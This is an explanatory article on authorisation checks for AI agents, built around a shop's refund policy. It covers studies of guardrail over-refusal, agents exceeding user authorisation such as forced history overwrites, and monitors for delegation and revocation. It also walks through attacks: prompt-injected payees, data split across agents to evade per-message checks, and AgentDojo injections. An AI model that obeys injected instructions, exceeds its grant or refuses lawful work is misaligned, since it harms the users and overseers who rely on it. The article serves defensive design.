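Jing and colleagues also collected 1,594 requests from public examples for the authorisation engines OpenFGA and Cedar. The engines supplied the correct answers, and these requests test only the decision. After setting some cases aside to check that the software worked, the researchers had 160 language cases and 1,215 engine requests left for the tests.

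### Eight guardrails, 160 cases

| Guardrail | Forbidden requests allowed (of 80) | Lawful requests allowed (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
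| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose open model, and gpt-oss-safeguard made no errors. Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 lawful requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It was therefore right in 55 per cent of cases, close to chance, even though the evidence was in its input. Its fixed hazard categories cover harmful content but not missing permission. Jing and colleagues included it as a control because its makers don't offer it as a permission check.

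A classifier used outside its purpose can also block too much. In *Parallax* (2026), which tests a guard for agent actions, the strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection in text caused 14 of those blocks. It labelled ordinary file, email and web operations as attacks with a confidence of 1.00.

Guardrails that accept a written policy can also be unreliable. Nemotron, a safety model from NVIDIA, received the policy and still allowed 58 forbidden requests. PolicyGuard also received it and allowed 47, but the researchers had to adapt PolicyGuard to judge a proposed action because it was built to assess an agent's record of actions.

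The prompts and settings differed between guardrails, so the table compares complete setups and can't show which underlying model is best. Qwen3.5-27B wrote about 1,350 tokens per decision, most of them reasoning, while Qwen3.5-9B wrote eight.

### Requests that an engine can already answer

The engine requests were harder for two of the three models tested. Of the 1,215 requests, the engines allow 767 and forbid 448.

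| Model | Correct | Forbidden requests allowed (of 448) | Lawful requests not allowed (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84.2% | 12 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | 111 |

Allowing everything would have been right 63.1 per cent of the time, so Qwen3.5-9B did only slightly better than no check. The test also contained 24 pairs of cases with the same policy and question but different stored facts, so that the engine allows one and forbids the other. Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in 4 pairs, gpt-oss-safeguard in 20 and Qwen3.5-27B in 23.

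Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval let a user named Bob view a folder. Bob owned a document in the folder, but the policy doesn't give a document's owner any right to the folder that contains it. Gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly denied Diana permission to view an expense she had submitted. The policy lets submitters edit their expenses and lets anyone who can edit an expense view it, so she should have been allowed to.

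Cedar and OpenFGA get all these requests right because their decisions define the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B wrote a median of 2,733 tokens per answer and was slightly less reliable. A shop that has already written its refund limits in Cedar therefore gains nothing by asking a model to apply them.

### When a block isn't a denial

A guardrail can also block a request because the software can't read its answer. To measure this, Jing and colleagues gave two models the same cases through four interfaces, with reasoning turned off:

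- *Direct review* asks for a single decision.
- *Structured review* asks for a JSON record with the decision, the policy's requirements, the findings and the supporting evidence.
- *Schema review* uses the same prompt as structured review but adds constrained decoding.
- *NeMo self-check* asks the toolkit's usual yes-or-no question.

They ran each combination three times. The table shows the lowest and highest results.

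| Model and interface | Forbidden requests allowed (of 80) | Lawful requests allowed (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, direct | 0–14 | 41–71 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, structured | 1–2 | 10–13 | 117–124 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, schema | 0–6 | 68–69 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, NeMo | 60–80 | 80 | 0–1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, direct | 0–2 | 73–74 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, structured | 0–1 | 45–51 | 48–50 |
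| Qwen3.5-27B, schema | 0 | 74–75 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, NeMo | 3–11 | 75–78 | 0 |

With structured review, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision in about three quarters of cases. The answers ended normally, well within the length limit, so a cut-off wasn't the cause. In an earlier run with the model's randomness set to zero, 124 of the 125 unusable answers had JSON syntax errors in the lists of evidence.

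That earlier run shows why a count of blocked actions can mislead. Structured review let none of the 80 forbidden requests through, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 didn't go through because the software couldn't read the model's answer, and the same fault stopped 67 of the 80 lawful requests.

Blocking a payment is still the right default when there is no readable decision, but the shop should log "denied" and "no decision" separately because they need different repairs. A formatting fault can also hide poor judgement. Once constrained decoding made every answer readable, Qwen3.5-9B allowed six forbidden requests in one run, compared with one under structured review. Qwen3.5-27B allowed none but wrongly denied five or six lawful requests in every run.

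Better totals can also hide lawful requests that stop working. In the run with zero randomness, switching Qwen3.5-9B from direct to schema review raised the number of lawful requests allowed from 60 to 71 and cut the number of forbidden requests allowed from five to none. But two lawful requests that had worked under direct review failed, including the $75 refund under Leah's delegation. In the three later runs, the same switch gained 13, 27 and 3 lawful requests and lost 1, 0 and 6, respectively. Only the gain of 27 was statistically significant, so some of the smaller changes may be random variation between runs.

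Jing and colleagues recommend that any change to a guardrail begin with a list of the lawful requests that must still succeed afterwards. If the changed guardrail rejects one of them, gains elsewhere don't make up for it. The shop's list could include a supervisor's refund of 240 and a clerk's refund of 90, each paired with a variant that the guardrail must refuse.

### Adding a second reviewer

Jing and colleagues tested whether two reviewers are safer than one by combining the models' saved decisions on the 1,215 engine requests. A request succeeded only if every reviewer allowed it.

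| Reviewers | Forbidden requests allowed (of 448) | Lawful requests allowed (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

Under this rule, adding a reviewer can only remove approvals. Qwen3.5-27B had wrongly approved one request, so adding gpt-oss-safeguard could correct at most that one error. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard failed to allow 179 lawful requests, only 8 of which Qwen3.5-27B had already denied. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard therefore blocked another 171 lawful requests, 166 because it denied them and 5 because it gave no usable decision.

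Qwen3.5-27B works better alone than paired with Qwen3.5-9B. Both setups make the same single wrong approval, but Qwen3.5-27B alone allows 109 more lawful requests. Compared with Qwen3.5-9B alone, the pair makes 260 fewer wrong approvals and loses only eight lawful ones. The order of the reviewers changes how many model calls the shop pays for, but not which requests succeed.

In the earlier shop example, 100 of 1,000 refunds of 240 each are forbidden. A wrong approval costs 240 and a needless review costs 4. If the error rates from the engine requests also applied to the shop, adding gpt-oss-safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B as a second reviewer would prevent 0.2 wrong refunds on average, saving about 54. It would also block about 200 lawful refunds, costing about 800. The second reviewer would pay for itself only if a wrong approval cost about 900 times as much as a needless review, but here it costs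 60 times as much.

The auto mode of Claude Code combines two stages in the opposite way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage flags tool calls that may exceed what the user authorised. A second stage reasons about the flagged calls and can approve them, but it cannot block calls that the first stage let through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. On 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its authorisation, it raised the share that the system missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

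Requiring every reviewer to allow a request adds false denials, and letting a second reviewer overturn a block adds false approvals, so neither way of combining reviewers reduces both kinds of error.

### Scoring the permitted use as well

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, build the cost of false denials into the score. Each test pairs a forbidden use of some data with a permitted use that the task requires. Let *D* be 1 if the forbidden use goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and let *A* be 1 if the permitted use succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

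*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*.

A system that blocks everything has *D* = 0 and *A* = 0, so it scores zero, the same as one that allows everything.

One experiment tested checks on data split between agents. Suppose one agent sends "12", another sends "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234 and proposes sending it to an outsider. No single message contains the code. A check that examined each message separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden proposals, while one that examined the combined messages let through none. Both checks allowed 459 of the 480 permitted proposals. The clerk's refund of 240 in three parts gets past a limit in the same way. The researchers built the fragments to pass the separate checks, so 413 doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary work. When models wrote the messages themselves, the forbidden data got past the separate checks in 3 of 60 tests.

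Another experiment used two values of the same type, one that the agent had to send and one that it must not. An attacking model had up to 24 rounds to find a way to extract the forbidden value. Zhang and colleagues compared three defences:

| Defence | Forbidden value disclosed | Both outcomes correct (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the type of data | 11–12% | 0% |
| Tell the reviewing model which value is permitted | 2–3% | 97% |
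| Also delete the forbidden value in code | 0% | over 99% |

Checking for the type of data blocked the forbidden value in most runs, but it never let the permitted value through in those runs. The zero in the last row covers only exact copies of the forbidden value. A separate test replaced exact matching with decoders for altered copies, such as values in another encoding. Fewer forbidden uses went ahead in 22 of 40 comparisons, but more did in 8, because a decoder could miss an unaltered copy. Exact matching is therefore still needed alongside a decoder.

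### The right permission, the wrong object

In one of the study's saved runs, a coordinator running on Qwen3-32B correctly reported that policy authorised sending a message about an operational record, and it wrote a correct candidate action. But in the action it finally selected, it added an extra full stop to the record's reference. The software compared the selected action with the registered one on five fields: object, operation, destination, principal and policy version. It rejected the action because the references differed.

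In the shop, the agent might correctly state that a supervisor may refund order A-1042, then propose a refund for "A-1042.", with a full stop included in the order number. Rejecting the proposal delays a legitimate refund, but accepting near matches would be worse, because the check could then also accept A-1024, which is a different order.

In the same case, a separate model received only the policy, the object's reference, the policy version and the candidate action. It selected the candidate unchanged, and the software carried it out. Zhang and colleagues tried four models in this role, and each made the correct selection in all 480 cases. This is weaker evidence of judgement than it seems, because the input stated whether the policy was "allow" or "deny". The model only had to follow a decision made elsewhere, which a few lines of ordinary code could do.

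Ordinary code did better than a model at another step, assembling a permitted record from its parts. Given the same valid fragments, the model completed 35 per cent of the permitted actions and code completed all of them. Neither carried out a forbidden action, so they would have scored the same on a test that counted only forbidden actions.

The study also found a tradeoff like the one with gpt-oss-safeguard. After a policy changed, agents that reread it completed all 120 permitted actions and took one wrong action in 240 tests. Adding a check on the policy version and the record behind each action prevented the wrong action but blocked 37 of the 120 permitted ones.

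Finally, Zhang and colleagues tested enforcement on 24 tasks adapted from AgentDojo. They told an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to carry out an attacker's action along with its real task. Enforcement cut the number of attacks carried out from 21 to 0 and raised the number of tasks that passed the benchmark's checks from 9 to 21. More tasks passed because the attacker's side effects no longer spoiled the final result. The agent's useful work didn't improve, and it made the exact required call in 5 tasks with or without enforcement. In an exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, enforcement stopped all the attacks, but the number of successful tasks fell from 15 to 6 out of 32. In all these tests the software had a record of the exact forbidden call, whereas a shop's check has to work out which calls are forbidden.

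### Evidence that someone else has collected

The two perfect scores on AuthorizationPairs come from only 80 forbidden requests. Even if those requests were independent, a guardrail that allowed none of them could have a true error rate of up to about 3.7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The uncertainty is larger than that because each of the 40 scenarios supplied two of the requests. Jing and colleagues drafted the scenarios with AI help, and the models may have seen the public Cedar and OpenFGA examples in training. The tests on engine requests covered three models and the comparison of interfaces covered two, all of them open.

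A bigger limitation is that every prompt contained the policy and the evidence needed to decide the request. In the shop, someone has to find the current delegation, check that it's genuine and put it in the prompt before the guardrail can judge the request.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, tested reviewers that had less information. Users gave ambiguous instructions, such as to cancel some jobs, and a model reviewed each command without access to the system it would change. When the reviewer had only the user's words and the command, unauthorised changes occurred in 10 of 96 runs. When it also had the agent's stated goal and a checked quotation from the user, they occurred in 2 of 96, but the number of runs that left authorised work unfinished rose from 76 to 87. Neither reviewer could check whether the command named the jobs the user meant.

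Anthropic found a similar weakness in a deployed product. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier code submission, not for a forced overwrite of the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 8 and 30 per cent.

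### When a model judge adds something

Claude Code's classifier is still useful because the alternative is often no real check. Users accept 93 per cent of manual permission prompts, and many stop reading them closely. In auto mode, fixed rules first allow actions such as reading a file, and the classifier judges most of the rest, where no rule can list every command that a user's request might cover. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026.

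A customer-service agent has a narrower range of actions, so fixed rules can cover more of them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) sorted the safety and security requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that fixed rules could enforce 74 per cent. The share was 42 of 51 in τ²-Bench, which covers customer service, and 34 of 57 in a medical benchmark. Fixed rules couldn't enforce requirements about tone and style, among others.

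A model can also help write the policy before any request arrives. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a model turns written access rules into a Cedar policy, and Cedar's own tools check the policy's parts. The shop could have a person review the resulting refund rule once, before Cedar applies it to any refund.

If nobody has written a rule, a model can try to predict what the person in charge would decide. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared models' decisions about app permissions with 14,682 decisions by smartphone users. Giving the model a user's stated preferences improved its agreement with that user, but following them strictly could be less safe, because users tend to grant too much. This approach suits a person's own phone better than the shop's money, because a clerk's preferences don't affect her limit.

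If the shop adds a model judge after the engine's fixed limits, the judge should send doubtful refunds to a supervisor instead of refusing them, because an extra reviewer can block many lawful requests.

Whether the judge is worthwhile depends on how many bad refunds, such as those for items the customer broke, the engine lets through. Suppose the judge catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly refers 5 per cent of the good ones, with the same costs of 240 per bad refund and 4 per referral. If 10 of every 1,000 refunds that pass the engine are bad, the judge saves 1,920 and costs about 230 in supervisors' time. The savings equal the cost at about one bad refund in 1,000. If the engine has all the relevant facts and lets through fewer than that, the judge costs more than it saves.

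## What checking by role would need to add

Role-conditioned verification means checking an answer or an action against the permissions of the role behind it. For the refund of 240, this looks like a single comparison of an amount with a limit. It is harder with an agent, because more than one role can be behind the call, someone may have delegated a permission to the agent and then withdrawn it, and part of the call may come from a stranger's email.

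### The person's role and the agent's role

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of principal: the human user, the organisation running the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the services the tools reach. A user can ask for something the organisation forbids, and an organisation can give an agent a tool that a particular user is not allowed to use.

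The shop's employees are clerks or supervisors, and it can also assign a role to each agent. A delivery assistant might be allowed only to read orders, and a refund assistant to pay refunds of up to 300. If the payment service checks only the agent's role, a clerk can get the refund assistant to pay 240, which she couldn't pay herself. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the requester doesn't have. If the service checks only the employee's role, a delivery assistant working for a supervisor can pay refunds that nobody meant it to pay.

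The service therefore has to check both roles and apply the lower limit. A supervisor can then refund up to 300 through the refund assistant, and a clerk up to 100. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language in which each call must satisfy both the user's permissions and a separate ceiling for the application. The software counts usage against each.

Role names can be misleading. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a sample policy for its authorisation system in which a "supervisor" may delegate to a "worker", but both are agents. A system prompt that begins "You are a refund supervisor" describes the model's job but gives it no permissions.

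### Asking a model to apply the role

Klisura and colleagues tested whether a model can apply a role's permissions itself. They used Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions paired with the database queries that answer them, and gave every database four roles. The first could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only selected columns of every table, and the fourth only a few tables without sensitive data.

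A query may access only the tables and columns that the role permits. A user who can read the table of students but not its email column should be refused when she asks for students' email addresses.

The researchers compared three designs:

- *Prompting.* One model receives the question, the user and the policy, and either writes a query or refuses.
- *Generator and verifier.* One model writes the query without the policy, and a second model compares the query with the policy.
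- *Fine-tuning.* The researchers train a small model further on examples of permitted queries and correct refusals.

They scored refusals with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall *R* (the share of forbidden requests that the system refused). F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Model | Spider: prompting | Spider: with verifier | BIRD: prompting | BIRD: with verifier |
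|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples in the prompt | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

Without examples in the prompt, the verifier raised GPT-4o-mini's recall on Spider from 0.71 to 0.86 and barely changed its precision. With examples, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the verifier on both collections, although Klisura and colleagues conclude that verification helps consistently. On Spider, precision fell from 0.84 to 0.70, so the system refused more permitted questions.

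Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider, 0.933 for Mistral-7B. The same model scored only 0.663 on BIRD, whose databases it hadn't trained on.

Long policies caused problems in every design. The short policies for BIRD averaged 2,700 characters and the long ones 22,700. The F1 of the two-model GPT pipeline fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones. Recall stayed high, at 0.95 and 0.97, but precision fell from 0.86 to 0.53, so nearly half of the refusals under long policies were false denials. The paper also reports that 33 per cent of forbidden requests got through under long policies, which conflicts with a recall of 0.97. Some figures in the same table must be wrong, because it gives another system an F1 higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible.

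These models date from early 2025 or before. More importantly, enforcing this rule doesn't require a model. The program Klisura and colleagues used to produce the correct answers already applies the rule exactly, and a database can do the same before it runs a query.

Permissions written in prose leave more room for error. OrgAccess is a synthetic benchmark of workplace requests, where the correct response is full access, partial access or rejection. The employee has one permission in easy cases, three in medium cases and five in hard cases. Klisura and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on these cases and averaged its F1 over the three responses. It scored 0.29 on easy cases, 0.23 on medium and 0.20 on hard. With a verifier, the scores were 0.38, 0.29 and 0.25. Without the verifier, the model never correctly granted full access in a medium or hard case.

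### Newer models, same task

Fei, Jiang and colleagues published a similar test with more models in July 2026, *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. They built 21,502 pairs of a role and a question across 53 databases, and added LiveSQLBench, which includes commands that change data. They counted a violation when a model answered a request it should have refused, or wrote a query that went outside the role's permissions. The table gives percentages of all requests.

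| Model | Violations: Spider | Violations: BIRD | Violations: LiveSQLBench | Wrong refusals: Spider | Wrong refusals: BIRD | Wrong refusals: LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 | 29.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 8.6 |

The newer models did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but their violation rates rose with the complexity of the databases. Part of that rise is because 76 per cent of requests are forbidden in LiveSQLBench, compared with 47 per cent in Spider. As a share of forbidden requests, GPT-5's violations were still about 6 per cent for Spider and 23 per cent for LiveSQLBench. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so current models may do better.

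Hiding the forbidden columns from the model raised GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD from 12.7 to 26.8 per cent. When the prompt left out a column that the question needed, the model often built a query from permitted columns instead of refusing. About 266 of its 410 violations touched only permitted data, so a database would run those queries and the user would get an answer to a different question. A mask that turns a refund of 240 into 24 fails in the same way.

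Fine-tuning mostly replaced violations with wrong refusals. On Spider, it cut an 8-billion-parameter model's violations from 50 to 6 per cent but raised its wrong refusals from zero to 20 per cent.

Fei, Jiang and colleagues want the database to keep enforcing the permissions. A model that can work out what they allow is still useful, because the database can only reject a finished query, while the model could explain the refusal at once or find a permitted query that answers the question. The starting design in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), from October, also applies fixed rules first and sends a question to a model only when the rules don't give a confident answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead adjust the model's internal activity to match the user's permissions (*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). They report up to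 86.5 per cent fewer violations, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is permitted.

### A grant stored as a record

Both database studies told the model who the user was and kept the roles fixed. Neither holds in the following case. Ana is a supervisor at the shop's Leeds branch, with a limit of 500. At 9.00 she lets a refund agent pay refunds for damaged goods, up to 300 per order and 900 in total. The shop stores her decision:

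```json
{
  "grant_id": "G-17",
  "granted_by": "employee-17",
  "holder": "refund-agent-3",
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "orders": "branch/leeds",
  "purpose": "refund/damaged",
  "max_per_order": 300,
  "total_left": 900,
  "payee": "verified_payment_method",
  "delegation_depth": 1,
  "expires": "17:00",
  "revoked": false
}
```

An ordinary guardrail would first need *a role from an authenticated source*, here Ana's login and the staff records, so that a customer can't raise the limit by claiming to be a supervisor.

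*Permissions stored as data* prevent two other failures that occur when a policy is pasted into a prompt. The pasted policy can be out of date, and a long one leads models to refuse permitted requests. When permissions are stored as data, the application retrieves only the grant that applies.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) shows how a program can compare such records. A permission consists of an action and a resource. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read a calendar for 2026 covers October 2026. The software starts with what the call needs, subtracts what each granted permission covers, and allows the call only if nothing remains. In the shop, a permission for the Leeds branch would cover order A-1042 without naming it.

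### Delegation that can only shrink

Ana has delegated part of her authority to the agent, and the agent may delegate part of that to a sub-agent. Without *a limit on delegation*, the refund agent could authorise its sub-agent to pay refunds of up to 1,000, which is more than Ana is allowed to pay.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, designed a monitor for delegated work. It sits outside the model and allows an action only if six conditions hold. They are given here with the failure each one prevents:

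| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The agent making the call holds the grant | One agent uses another's grant |
| The action's purpose lies within the grant's purpose | A grant for damaged goods pays a goodwill credit |
| The grant includes the operation | An agent that may look up an order refunds it |
| The grant covers every label on the data | A permitted tool sends the wrong data |
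| The grant includes the destination | The agent sends customer data to an outside address |
| This grant and all the grants above it are active | A queued task runs after someone cancels it |

Each label names a kind of data, such as "customer record". The system that stores the data attaches the label, so the monitor doesn't have to infer it from the text.

A new grant must also fit inside its parent, the grant it comes from. Its purpose must fall within the parent's purpose, its labels, operations and destinations must all be in the parent's sets, and it must allow fewer further delegations than the parent does. DelegateGuard has no field for an amount of money, so the shop would add a rule that the new grant's limit can't exceed the parent's. The refund agent could then delegate authority to issue refunds up to 200, but not up to 350.

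The shop should repeat the comparison at each payment. If Ana becomes a clerk at 11.00, her own limit drops to 100, and a grant of 300 that was valid earlier is now too large.

If the shop compares each new grant only with its parent, the refund agent could give two sub-agents the full 900 each. Both grants would pass, although together they allow 1,800. To prevent this, the shop has to deduct every payment from the sub-agent's grant and all the grants above it. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined use among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

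### Purpose

*Purpose* restricts the reason for an action. DelegateGuard writes purposes as paths, so "refund/damaged" lies within "refund" but not within "delivery". In AgentCap, the policy lists the purposes for which an agent may use each tool, and the model has to declare one with every call.

Suresh and Gao don't treat the declaration as proof of what the agent is doing, since the model supplies it. The declaration prevents an agent from getting a permission for one declared purpose and reusing it for another. But a model that has read hostile instructions could declare "damaged" for any refund, so the shop should look for a damage claim on order A-1042 in its own records and take the purpose from there.

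### The payee in the email

Suppose the refund function also takes a payee, and an email from the customer's address reads, "My old card is closed, so please pay the 240 into account 7731." The amount is within Ana's grant, the order belongs to Leeds and the goods are damaged. The email might be from the customer or from someone who has broken into her account.

*Argument provenance*, a record of where each argument came from, lets the shop catch this. In AgentCap, the policy writer marks the recipient of a payment as protected and classifies sources of text as trusted or untrusted. The software records the values from each source and rejects a protected argument if its value comes only from untrusted sources. If the same account number also appears in a trusted source, the payment can go ahead.

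The shop has to choose its trusted sources carefully. Progent's and AgentCap's tests both treat the user's request as trusted, but the shop must treat the customer's email as untrusted.

A check on origin alone would also leave an honest customer unpaid if their card had been closed. Shivakumar and colleagues let a policy specify which lookup supplies a value, such as the address field of a staff directory. If a later lookup returns a different address, the software discards the earlier one and blocks the call. The shop could use the payee in its verified payment records. Once the customer had logged in, registered account 7731 and passed the payment provider's checks, the lookup would return that account. An attacker who can change the records can still redirect the refund.

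### Revocation and money already spent

At 11.50 the refund agent passes a refund of 240 to a sub-agent, which puts it in a queue. At noon Ana revokes the refund agent's grant. If the software checks only the sub-agent's own grant, which Ana did not revoke, it will still pay the refund.

Checking by role would need to add *revocation that reaches every later grant*. When someone revokes a grant in DelegateGuard, the monitor also revokes all the grants below it. AgentCap checks each link in the chain whenever an agent uses a permission, and in its sample policy a permission to send money lasts only 30 seconds. The short lifetime helps if a revocation notice is lost, but the agent could still send money until the permission expires.

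The application also needs *spending state*, a running record of what the agent has already used. In Agenra, the software deducts a use before it calls the tool and doesn't restore it if the call fails. With a single-use permission, this stops an automatic retry from paying twice. But a payment that really failed also uses up the permission, so an employee has to restore it.

AgentCap's budget counts calls, not money. A budget of one allows a single refund of any size, so the shop would still need its own counter for the 900.

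### Who approves, and what they approve

*Separating the requester from the approver* prevents people from approving their own requests. The software should compare the people behind the request and the approval, because two agents working for the same clerk have different identifiers but both act on that clerk's authority.

When Ana's own agent proposes a refund of 320, Ana can allow it because her limit is 500. Her approval widens her grant but doesn't add a second opinion, so a shop that wants two people to agree on large refunds has to ask another supervisor.

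AgentCap can prevent an agent from holding two permissions in the same session, such as requesting and approving refunds. That rule doesn't stop someone from requesting a refund in one session and approving it in another, so the shop also needs to compare identities across sessions.

The last addition is *binding the permission to the executed call*. AgentCap issues a token, a signed record that a separate gateway checks just before the tool runs. To issue one, the software requires that:

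- it has not locked the agent out
- the tool is in its catalogue
- protected arguments have an acceptable source
- the policy permits the declared purpose
- the agent's trust score, which falls after denied or abnormal calls, is high enough
- the agent already holds any permissions that this one depends on
- the new permission doesn't create a forbidden combination

The token contains the agent, the session, the action, the resource, the declared purpose, the expiry time and the number of calls allowed. It has no field for the call's arguments, and in the sample policy the resource is all transfers from a bank account. A token issued for a refund of 90 would therefore also match a refund of 240 if anything changed the call before it reached the gateway. The shop should add the exact order, amount and payee to the token, as with a supervisor's approval.

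With all these additions, Ana's grant gives the following decisions. Each row assumes no earlier refund on the order.

| Time | Proposed action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.30 | Refund 240 on A-1042 to the original card | Allow | Every condition holds |
| 9.30 | Refund 240 on A-1042 to the account in the email | Deny | No trusted source for the payee |
| 10.00 | Refund 320 on another damaged order | Ask Ana | Above the agent's limit, within hers |
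| 10.30 | Let a sub-agent refund up to 350 | Deny | Wider than the agent's own grant |
| 11.00 | Refund 60 as a goodwill gesture | Deny | Outside the purpose |
| 12.01 | Refund 240 on A-1042 to the original card | Deny | Ana revoked the grant at noon |

### How the two designs did in tests

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with 45 attacks across five kinds of office work, including sorting email and reviewing code. The two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 cases, and the monitor blocked all of them. This mainly confirms that the software follows its own rules, because every attack involved something the grant didn't include.

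A more informative test used longer conversations. The monitor reduced leaks of secret data from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to 9. With the monitor running, the agents also completed all 45 matching tasks that contained no attack. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent has to post comments that outsiders can read.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks. A monitor that ignores the content of messages can't tell a leak from a code review, so if it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow a comment containing a secret to be posted in the same place. This limit is the counterpart of the one on checks that read only the text.

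In a related test, a simple list of permitted destinations let data leak as often as DelegateGuard did. But the list also allowed all ten actions that involved a revoked grant or the wrong kind of data, which DelegateGuard blocked.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt-injection attacks.

| Benchmark and agent | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when not under attack |
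|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks used an argument the policy hadn't protected, or text it hadn't marked as untrusted. Others needed only a written reply, which a check on tool calls can't stop. The researchers ran each test once, with policies they had written from the benchmark's own tools and tasks. Such policies could block more legitimate work at a shop whose customers make unexpected requests.

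The tests support the parts of these designs that deal with delegation, revocation and the source of arguments. They provide little evidence about employees' roles, because neither compared a clerk's call with the same call from a supervisor. AgentCap's token identifies the agent and the session but not the employee, so the shop would have to link each session to an employee and a role.

### A validator that calls a policy engine

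A developer who already uses Guardrails AI could put a first check in a custom validator. Here `engine.decide` stands for a call to the shop's policy engine:

```python
class RefundAuthorised(Validator):
    def validate(self, value, metadata):
        session = metadata["session"]  # set at login, not by the model
        try:
            decision = engine.decide(
                person=session.employee_id,
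                agent=session.agent_id,
                grant=session.grant_id,
                action="issue_refund",
                order=value["order_id"],
                amount=value["amount"],
                payee=value["payee"],
            )
        except EngineError:
            decision = "deny"
        if decision == "allow":
            return PassResult()
        return FailResult(error_message="This refund needs approval.")
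```

As for any action proposal, the developer should set the failure action to `exception`. If the engine is unavailable, the validator fails the call.

The validator gives the agent an early answer, so it can tell the customer that a supervisor has to look at the refund. Several things must stay outside it:

- *Identity and roles* come from the login and the staff records. The validator only passes them on.
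- *Grants and revocations* belong in a shared store, so that Ana's decision at noon reaches every application at once.
- *The spending counter* can't be in the validator, because the framework may run a validator several times for one request. If each run deducted 240, the grant could run out before anyone got a refund.
- *Approvals* come from a separate screen where the approver has logged in. The agent must have no way to create one.
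- *The final decision and the payment credentials* belong to a gateway in front of the payment service. The gateway asks the engine again, deducts the amount and pays, without letting another refund on the same grant in between.

With this arrangement, a mistake in the validator can delay a refund or give the customer a wrong answer, but it can't move money.

### What the extra checks cost

Someone has to write the policies, and small mistakes can have large effects. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the grants for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Making the purpose too broad caused the monitor in their set-up to block all 45 legitimate tasks.

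Rules can also conflict in ways that are hard to spot. Suresh and Gao used an automatic analysis to check a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, and found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required the agent to hold a permission that another rule forbade combining with deletion.

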